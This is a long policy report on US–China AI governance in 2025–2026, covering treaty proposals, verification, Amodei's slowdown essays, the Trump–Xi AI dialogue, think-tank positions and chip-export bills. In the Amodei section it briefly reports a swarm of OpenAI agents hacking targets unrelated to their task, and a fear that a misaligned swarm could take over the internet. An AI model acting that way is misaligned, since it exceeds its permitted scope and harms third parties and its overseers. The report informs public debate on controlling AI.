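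Intelligence agencies would look for anything the owners had not declared. They could interview AI researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers, who might be especially willing to talk if they feared extinction themselves. MIRI's draft also provides for challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. However, the executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its only members at first would be China and the United States. Either could block an inspection of its own site, which seems a serious flaw in a treaty designed for countries that don't trust each other.

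### The hawks' objections

Hawks worry most about cheating. Plan A estimates that a search would find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid 1.5% of the chips on its territory, it would have about 27,000 H100-equivalents, based on ChinaTalk's median estimates. It would need to spread them across at least three sites to keep each site below 10,000. If it could link the sites efficiently, the chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about ten hours.

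MIRI's draft would halt legal AI development, so a secret project would only have to surpass a fixed level of capability. Under Plan A, legal projects keep improving and have nearly all the chips. Plan A calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is a strong argument for letting AI advance during an agreement, although it also means that the agreement has a deadline.

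Better algorithms would weaken either plan. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that would take 16 H100s two years to train today would take them 81 days with the methods available in two years, and nine days with those available in four. The council could lower the limits in response, but Washington and Beijing would both have to approve the change. Emergency changes would lapse after 30 days without their approval.

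MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Plan A would instead make research public. This alarmed one reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, who expected somebody to publish a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted to confine such knowledge to people with security clearances, including Chinese officials in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones. Another reader replied that both governments would then know the method and could use it secretly. One of the planners added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

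Tracking people will not be enough if AI systems do the research. The MIRI draft, written in 2025, leaves companies fairly free to run the models that existed then, because Scher and colleagues judged that those models could not obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If coding agents are already speeding up AI research, as Rendall and colleagues suggest, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask models to do. Scher and colleagues expect that to be harder and more intrusive than monitoring training.

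Another objection is that a treaty would give up the democracies' lead. Scher and colleagues accept this as a drawback of their plan, but they may concede too much. American companies could keep running their best existing models, while Chinese companies could not legally train new ones to match them. The United States would also start with about seven times as many chips as China for running the permitted models. A freeze would stop the Americans from extending their lead, but Beijing might object that it would also stop China from catching up.

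Plan A is more generous to China, but Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington is most likely to reject the terms that attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. A deal that kept the United States far ahead would look to China like containment. Scott Alexander thinks China would accept Plan A because it is losing and would benefit from an enforced tie, which supports Friedman's point about Washington. The planners' best reply is the danger of losing control of AI, but Americans would have to believe that the danger is real.

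Governments that agreed on the danger would still have to decide when to raise the ceiling. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains in detail how to make computing power visible but includes no procedures for making decisions. Under the procedure in MIRI's draft, the existing limits would stay in place if the parties disagreed. That suits people who want a long halt, but a government that thought the systems were safe would have a growing reason to leave the agreement.

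Hawks also distrust Beijing's promises. In 2015 Xi Jinping said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but it later installed missiles there. Both plans are meant to work without trust, and inspectors inside Chinese data centres would partly address the complaint that only American courts enforce such rules. Beijing also has reason to doubt American promises, since the United States abandoned its 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in less than three years.

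### Two nuclear precedents

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, is an example of successful arms control. It limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and required each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. The two countries told each other where their weapons were, shared data from missile tests and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. START I and its successor, New START, lasted for decades. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

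Counting chips resembles counting missiles, which is encouraging, but better algorithms make the same number of chips three times as powerful each year, which does not happen with missiles. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Aschenbrenner's point about cheating also applies, because a secret superintelligence could matter far more than a few hidden warheads would have.

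The Non-Proliferation Treaty failed in North Korea even though detection worked. Intelligence from other countries led international inspectors to suspect that North Korea was hiding plutonium, and they demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. United Nations sanctions did not stop the programme.

MIRI's draft tries to close this loophole by requiring a departing country to surrender its chips and by authorising force if that country tries to build superintelligence. Yet nobody used force to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and attacking China or the United States would be far more dangerous. Kill switches, which Scher and colleagues and Kokotajlo list as an option, might be a less violent penalty. But each country would need to be sure that its own switch would work and that its rival could not shut down its data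 centres on a false accusation.

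## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and the Trump–Xi talks

Washington and Beijing have agreed to far less than any of these plans would need. In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The Biden administration held an earlier round in Geneva in 2024. The former American officials in Chow's article favoured the talks because Washington could use them to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

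Calls for a slowdown grew separately that summer, mostly from inside the AI companies. In June Anthropic wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code and was increasingly able to design its own successors. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had 172 million views when Mok (2026) described it in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

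### What Amodei asked for

Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. In January he had called substantially slowing AI untenable.

The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets unrelated to their task. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

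He also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too simple to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Trying to fix their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

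His plan has three steps, and training would continue throughout. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

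Amodei accepts that a global slowdown "will require cooperation with China", but he calls a Chinese lead a "grave danger". The fullest account of how he would reconcile these views comes from a hostile source, the Chinese news site Guancha. He argues that any deal would need strict verification, because China would gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States slowed down and China only pretended to. Until such a deal exists, democracies should slow down only as much as they can without losing their lead. To protect that lead, he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, and to restrict distillation.

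The next day Amodei told CBS that everyone should eventually accept a speed limit, though he didn't know whether that was possible. He also said that he has "a hawkish position on China", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). Few people in AI safety accept that label so readily. Shultz accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War.

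Amodei says that pacing need not end the United States' lead, but this is doubtful if China does not slow down too. If American companies took an extra year or two to reach some dangerous level of capability while Chinese companies kept to their current schedule, the American lead would shrink by that much.

| US lead at the start | After a one-year delay | After a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (early 2026) | China leads by 8 months | China leads by 20 months |
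| 7 months (average for 2023–2025) | China leads by 5 months | China leads by 17 months |
| 12 months (low end of Anthropic's target) | Level | China leads by 12 months |
| 24 months (high end of Anthropic's target) | US leads by 12 months | Level |

The United States could take even the shorter delay and stay ahead only if it led by more than a year, which it has rarely if ever done since 2023. The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would probably slow down somewhat if the Americans did. But it shows why Amodei puts chip controls and a slowdown in the same essay. His plan requires the controls to delay China by about as much time as the Americans spend on safety.

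### Objections from Beijing and from Trump

China's state media and ministries rejected the essay within two days. A Global Times editorial called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan (2026) observed in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy.

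Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Global Times is a state newspaper and chose whom to quote, but Xiao's comment should still worry Amodei because she has argued that the two countries can build AI safety together despite their distrust. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

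On 13 September, Trump objected to slowing down for the opposite reason, arguing that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. Their objection is fair against a long American slowdown that China ignores, as the table shows. It is less fair to Amodei, who wanted to slow down only as far as the lead allowed and to deny China the chips it needed to catch up. At the time, Trump's administration was approving sales of H200 chips to China.

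The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei by the evening of 12 September, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had come out against a slowdown two days earlier. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought their models were dangerous, they were free to slow down by themselves. Amodei's answer is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. By the same reasoning, the other chief executives' support is less impressive, because agreeing that everyone should slow down required no sacrifice from them.

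### What the two presidents agreed

American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks on the weekend of 19–20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

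Xi then visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government's account appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the passages on AI from both.

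| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers because he dislikes the word "AI". China's text does not use the term. Trump uses it to mean any AI, so the two governments have not necessarily agreed to discuss superintelligence as people in AI safety use the word.

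They otherwise agreed on the same two things, to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up the channel. Neither passage limits what either country may build, provides for inspections or mentions a slowdown. China's list of eight results, which puts AI seventh, doesn't mention chips either.

The incident channel could still be useful, because it resembles the secure lines that MIRI's researchers propose for reporting accidents. But Berkowitz reports that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. Without such rules, a government whose own company had lost control of its agents might be tempted to keep quiet and hope that nobody traced the attack. (Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.)

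By 28 September, two weeks after its ministries denounced Amodei, the Chinese government sounded pleased. It was calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### From the summit to December

Trump met the heads of the technology companies at the White House on 29 September. The companies had asked the government to enforce a slowdown, but it told them to carry on. Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

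On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the date fits the timetable in both governments' texts. Eight days later the administration restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, one of the measures Amodei had requested in September. By early December the dialogue had produced no publicly known joint limits on AI.

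In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei applauded the hotline and restated his third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Most of the essay is about American law. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, to set speed limits that would prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and to pace the most advanced models. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

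On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a rival proposal that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

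One advantage of using perplexity in an agreement with China is that outsiders could check most of the best Chinese models without entering a Chinese data centre, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can measure its perplexity. However, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the method behind R1. A limit on perplexity might not catch the gains from reinforcement learning.

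In early December Amodei moved slightly closer to supporting a pause. He said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries took part, though he doubted such an agreement would last (EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*). He still preferred to slow AI with a mix of regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation, the last two of which would mainly affect China.

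### Whether chip denial defeats a joint slowdown

In comments to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

A country can, in principle, withhold technology from a rival and still negotiate limits with it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced computers and many other goods, yet Washington and Moscow signed arms treaties. A country that is behind may also welcome a slowdown by the leader, since it has most to fear from the leader's sudden success. But Moscow negotiated those treaties when it had roughly as many nuclear weapons as Washington. Amodei would deny China the main input to the technology he wants to limit and ask it to accept inspectors while it was behind.

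Hawks can point to Beijing's actions, rather than its statements, as evidence that denying China chips doesn't stop it from talking. The chip controls were almost four years old when Xi came to Washington, and he agreed to the dialogue less than two weeks after his ministries had attacked Amodei for wanting to tighten them. They are right, but this proves little about a slowdown, because talking commits neither side to much and the two presidents had already agreed in May to new talks.

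To cooperation advocates, the same events show that Beijing accepts cooperation without conditions about chips but treats a slowdown tied to such conditions as containment. They can add that China is not hostile to slowing down in itself, since some of its policy experts told Sheehan and Zhuang they were interested in it. Their best evidence, however, is Washington's response to Amodei. He and Aschenbrenner had both assumed that a country with a lead would use part of it for safety, but when Amodei proposed doing so, the president cited the lead as a reason not to.

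Another president might decide differently, but this president's view fits the race models, in which a larger American lead makes China more willing to pause and the United States less willing.

The episode was a poor test of whether Beijing would accept a slowdown, because nobody with the power to slow American AI offered to do so. China's ministries were responding to a company's plan, which they could reject without giving anything up. A real offer would have to include something for China besides safety. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written before Xi's visit, suggested that both countries limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Such a limit would formally bind both sides equally, and Washington wouldn't need to announce that it was keeping China behind. China would still be behind, because it has about a seventh of America's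 computing power and its chips generally do less work per watt.

IFP would start with a smaller step, in which the two governments use their dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. Its report also recommends extending the American lead, to buy time and increase "US leverage in international negotiations", according to the summary in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Like Amodei, IFP combines cooperation with keeping a lead, but it would initially demand less of China. Guidelines do not require either country to give up chips or slow down, so Beijing could work on them while the export controls remained. The conflict between cooperating and keeping a lead would return once the two governments had to decide how far ahead the United States would be when both slowed down.

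## Where think tanks and safety organisations stand on China

IFP wants both a longer American lead and an agreement with China, and several other organisations have similarly mixed views. The labels "hawk" and "cooperation advocate" therefore distinguish the organisations less well than their answers to four questions do: whether Washington should tighten its chip controls, whether an American lead makes AI safer, whether the two countries should agree to limit frontier AI, and whether talk of a race is false or harmful.

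### Broad agreement on chips

These organisations disagree least about chip controls. In January 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule allowing H200 chip sales to China. Janet Egan and James Sanders explain in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that Chinese customers may buy up to half as many of each permitted chip as American customers have bought, and that the US government takes a 25% cut. They estimate the limit at almost 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, more than twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026. They call strong controls the "surest path" to American leadership, but concede that the American lead in computing power would still widen if US capacity kept tripling each year and sales to China stayed fixed.

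The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also thinks the sales would seriously help Chinese developers. Its *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the maximum sales would raise China's processing power over 250% above its projected baseline for 2026. That baseline is probably close to a year's Chinese production. The same chips would add about a third to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies can already use.

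Some critics add that the sales don't achieve their own aims. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), Tang and Tran find that the H200 policy doesn't appear to have weakened China's drive to replace American chips. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim dispute the claim that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive, arguing that if having fewer chips led to better ideas, start-ups with hardly any would lead the industry. They also wanted the H20 restricted. The administration restricted it two months later, then reversed the decision.

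Helen Toner, now CSET's interim executive director, told senators in April 2026 that control over chips was "the best lever we have" in AI competition with China, according to *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing On China’s Theft* (2026), a release from Senator Dick Durbin's office.

The organisations disagree much more about what to do with a lead and whether to negotiate. A dash in the table means the publication named in the first column does not answer the question, though the organisation may have answered it elsewhere.

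| Organisation and publication | Tighten chip controls? | Is a US lead a safety measure? | Agree limits with China? | Is the race narrative false or harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2026 | Yes | Wants a lead for national security | – | – |
| IAPS, 2026 | Warns about H200 sales | – | – | – |
| RAND: Lin and Heim in RAND commentary, February 2025 | Yes | Wants a lead to counter China | – | – |
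| RAND: Chase and Marcellino, quoted in RAND newsletter, August 2025 | – | – | Some cooperation, starting now | – |
| CSET: Toner's testimony, released by CSET (2026) in April | Yes, in her spoken answers | Only if people keep control of AI | – | Says AI itself would win the race |
| Anthropic, May 2026, and Amodei, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with strict verification | – |
| IFP, 2026 | – | Yes, it buys time and leverage | Joint guidelines first | – |
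| Center for AI Safety: Hendrycks and co-authors, March 2025 | Yes | Opposes a US monopoly on superintelligence | Deterrence first | Bids for dominance invite sabotage |
| Carnegie: Sheehan, July 2026 | Keep controls out of safety talks | – | Binding deals probably impossible for now | Wants to calm race dynamics |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | – | As a fallback | Yes, a rising cap | – |
| MIRI: Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | No sales outside the treaty | No | Yes, a halt | – |
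| Future of Life Institute: Brakel, September 2024 | – | No | Yes | Harmful, could lead to nuclear war |

Other organisations are easier to classify by what they do. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which puts it close to MIRI. The Special Competitive Studies Project, founded by Eric Schmidt, works to strengthen America's technological position against China. The Safe AI Forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists drafted their red lines, and Concordia AI hosts a safety forum at China's World AI Conference. Organisations that convene such meetings need American and Chinese experts to keep attending, which gives them a reason to stay out of disputes over chips. Forethought, a research group, studies how to prepare for an intelligence explosion, which doesn't commit it to any particular policy on China.

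### CSET and the charge of escalation

CSET helped make the case for chip controls but also tried to calm exaggerated fears of Chinese AI. People who blame CSET for raising tension point to the controls. Jacobin's article on the movement quotes Saif Khan, then a CSET researcher, who urged senators in March 2021 to control chip exports tightly. In the same testimony, he asked them to look for ways to work with China and "avoid races to the bottom". The magazine found this combination paradoxical.

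Some people in the effective altruism movement remember CSET differently. One recalled that it had been known for opposing escalation, and that its early research showed Chinese AI to be less advanced than many in Washington believed. This person said the researchers wanted to correct the error partly because it was feeding an arms race. Another replied that the chip controls were a central example of hawkishness. The first accepted that the controls were harder to defend, but said some supporters had liked them because they set China back without bringing the United States closer to AGI.

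Both accounts can be right. Evidence that China is behind suggests both that America doesn't need a crash programme and that it can keep China behind. The chip controls affected Beijing directly, whereas few Chinese officials can have felt any benefit from a calmer assessment of their laboratories. CSET's work on chips therefore probably did more to raise tension than its other research did to lower it. CSET's influence on the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project is much more doubtful. The commission heard two testimonies from CSET, and someone who skimmed them found that neither clearly supported or opposed a race.

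Toner still combines the two strands. In May 2025 she called the export controls a huge success despite their imperfect enforcement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025). A year later, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she warned against making policy as if Chinese advances rested solely on theft. Anthropic had reported 16 million exchanges, through more than 24,000 accounts, that it judged to be distillation by three Chinese companies. Toner thought distillation helped the companies but was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. Five months later, the American agencies described it as the core of the companies' strategy.

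Helen Toner told Senator Josh Hawley that, as things stood, the AI would win any race between the United States and China. Max Tegmark says almost the same thing, but he concludes that the United States should not race. Toner wants American companies to stay ahead, though not "at the expense of AI overrunning the entire planet".

### Disagreement within RAND and Carnegie

RAND publishes differing views on China. Lin and Heim wanted tighter export controls. A RAND report of February 2026 warned that overly restrictive controls could hollow out American industry, according to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026). *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026), also published by RAND, calls for Washington to recalibrate the controls and give more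 support to American open models.

Chase and Marcellino's case for cooperation is compatible with any of these positions. They argue that the US and China need to begin careful diplomacy now to keep their competition over AGI from turning into a war that neither wants. A government could follow that advice while banning all chip sales to China.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also examines what the United States might give away by cooperating. It notes that developers can use a test of a model's hacking ability to train that ability. Research into how models work internally is meant to make them safer, but in a few cases it has led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies short of chips.

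Sheehan, at Carnegie, accepts that sharing safety techniques could also make an adversary's models more capable, and he proposes weighing the two effects. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Nobody can measure either percentage, so negotiators would have to argue about them case by case. Under his approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons and learn what the other was doing, and any binding agreement would be a bonus.

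Many hawks could accept this kind of cooperation because it leaves both the controls and the race in place. Sheehan concedes that it may not be enough. Carnegie takes no institutional positions, so neither his proposal nor the other essays it publishes represent its official view. One of those essays accuses Trump of wasting a summit with Xi that could have addressed AI safety.

### MIRI's treaty and its chip restrictions

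Both CNAS and MIRI would withhold chips from some countries, but MIRI would withhold them only from countries outside its proposed treaty, which China would help to lead. Until China signed, a hawk and a supporter of the treaty could vote for the same export rule. After that they would disagree, because the hawk would still want to keep China behind.

The treaty also depends on China's willingness to take part, and MIRI has collected evidence of that willingness. *Promising signals on AI governance from China* summarises a memo in which MIRI argues that Chinese officials, scientists and state-linked bodies have shown interest in global AI governance since at least 2017. At Davos in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked competition between countries a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious and serious threat that people ignore. He said China was ready to take part in discussions centred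 on the United Nations. Such statements are good evidence that China would join talks but weak evidence that it would accept inspectors. MIRI also has a reason to read them generously, because it wants a treaty.

The Future of Life Institute's argument depends less on Chinese goodwill. Brakel wrote in 2024 that a race would be dangerous even if someone learned to control superintelligence, because the race could provoke a pre-emptive attack. In September 2026 the institute welcomed calls at the United Nations to pace AI but asked for "practical solutions".

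### Positions that moved

Anthropic changed the most between 2024 and 2026. Amodei went from proposing the entente to calling for a slowdown, but he supported chip controls and an American lead throughout.

In 2019 CNAS publicised a warning about the perception of a race, and in 2026 it publicised a report that discussed strikes on Chinese data centres. The two had different authors and addressed different questions, so the contrast may reflect the subjects Washington now takes seriously more than a change of mind at CNAS.

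MIRI kept the same basic position between 2023 and its 2025 treaty draft but made it more detailed. The AI Futures Project first described a race and later proposed a deal to prevent one.

Think tanks with no particular history in AI safety have also taken up the subject. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. The Center for American Progress argued that the administration should at least discuss pacing with Beijing. It suggested a "red phone" for urgent safety concerns and an agreed definition of the threats that would require a slowdown. In June Brookings published a podcast whose summary says that the idea of an AI race "flattens and oversimplifies" what the two countries want.

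### More than two camps

An organisation's view on restricting chip sales is a poor guide to its view on an international agreement. Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and MIRI all support restrictions, but Anthropic wants to extend the American lead, the Center for AI Safety wants to deter anyone from seeking dominance, and MIRI wants to halt the advance towards superintelligence everywhere.

The table shows at least four positions. CNAS and Lin and Heim want a lead over China for national security reasons that would hold even if AI posed no risk of extinction. Anthropic and IFP want one partly to gain time for safety and a stronger position in negotiations. The Center for AI Safety and Sheehan expect the rivalry to continue and try to make it less dangerous, by very different means. MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Futures Project put an agreement first. Anthropic and MIRI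 come closest to the usual picture of two camps, because both fear losing control of AI but disagree about whether the lead or the agreement should come first.

Most supporters of chip controls in the table have a dash in the last column because they don't discuss whether race rhetoric does harm. Their silence is weak evidence of what they think, since someone writing a short brief about H200 sales has little reason to bring it up.

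These publications also don't show what individual staff believe. Researchers move between the organisations and write for more than one of them. Lin had helped with research at CSET and the Special Competitive Studies Project before writing for RAND, and Hanna Dohmen of CSET co-wrote the RAND paper on open models. Funding is also a poor guide, since RAND's researchers disagree with one another despite sharing an employer. In the report by Abraham and colleagues, RAND says that its donors do not influence its findings.

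Private opinions may be more or less hawkish than published ones. One member of the effective altruism movement suspected that people became more hawkish after working in Washington, where doubting the urgency of beating China puts them at a disadvantage. Some of them may therefore sound tougher in print than they do in private. But another member described a security conference in Las Vegas where many people who worried about extinction expressed very hawkish opinions, while most of the movement's members online opposed an arms race.

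## How the split has changed political alliances

Neither camp can pass a law by itself, so each has looked for allies who care about other things. People who want to keep chips from China have worked with conservatives who see China as an enemy. People who want an international agreement have found support from the left, religious figures, peace campaigners, and some of President Trump's populist supporters.

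### The chip bills in Congress

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China or other countries under arms embargoes. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the bill, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-sponsored it. In September 2025, Brad Carson and Oren Cass asked Congress to keep it in the annual defence bill (*Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, Carson and Cass, 2025). Carson heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safety laws, and Cass signed for American Compass, a conservative think tank. They argued that American firms, universities and start-ups should not be last in line for scarce chips, an argument that could persuade senators who have never thought about superintelligence.

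Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, while Nvidia and the chip industry's trade association opposed it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans to drop it. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration worried the act would conflict with recent chip deals with China and with a plan to flood world markets. The Senate passed the act in October as part of its defence bill. Carson called this "a major win for U.S. economic competitiveness and national security" in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*.

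The win lasted two months, until negotiators left the act out of the final defence bill in December after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). The bill, which included new limits on American investment in Chinese AI, passed the House by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20 (PYMNTS's *Defense Spending Law Restricts US Investment in Chinese Tech Companies*).

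Trump's approval of H200 sales that month prompted another bill. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which treats chips much like weapons. In the January version, the government would have to tell Congress 30 days before licensing the sale of an H200 or similar chip to China, and Congress could vote to block the sale. The bill would cancel existing licences and ban sales of more powerful chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. It would also ban sales of any future chip that Nvidia designed to fall just below that limit.

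The ban is the stronger part. As Khawam explains, Congress has had the same 30-day procedure for arms sales since the 1970s. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block sales, and none has succeeded, because the president can veto them.

A few days before the committee voted, around a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill over two days. Their posts shared phrases, and two contained the same typing error. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* found signs of a coordinated campaign but did not establish who paid for it, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. Sacks endorsed a post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority. The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, with support from American Compass and the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

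The same committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The act is meant to expose smuggling by making companies track their chips. Four Republicans and four Democrats originally sponsored it in the House. FDD Action (2026), the foundation's lobbying arm, endorsed the act as a way to win what the group calls a "global AI arms race" with China.

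| Bill | Main provision | Vote | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American customers get chips first | Passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the defence bill | Left out of the final bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months and lets Congress review other sales | House committee, 42–2 | Leaders agreed to put it in the next defence bill |
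| Chip Security Act | Requires location or inventory tracking | House committee, 42–0 | Same |
| MATCH Act | Pushes allies to restrict chipmaking equipment | House committee approved it | Same |

Senators put the last three bills into their draft of the next defence bill in July 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item that Banks's office reposted, called this "a big win for China hawks". A scandal in November also helped the bills. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair, reportedly with an executive whom the US government believes spied for China. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes demands from both parties for an investigation. Huang told lawmakers that he did not believe the woman was a spy (*Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks*, AP,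 2026), and Nvidia reinstated him after 11 days.

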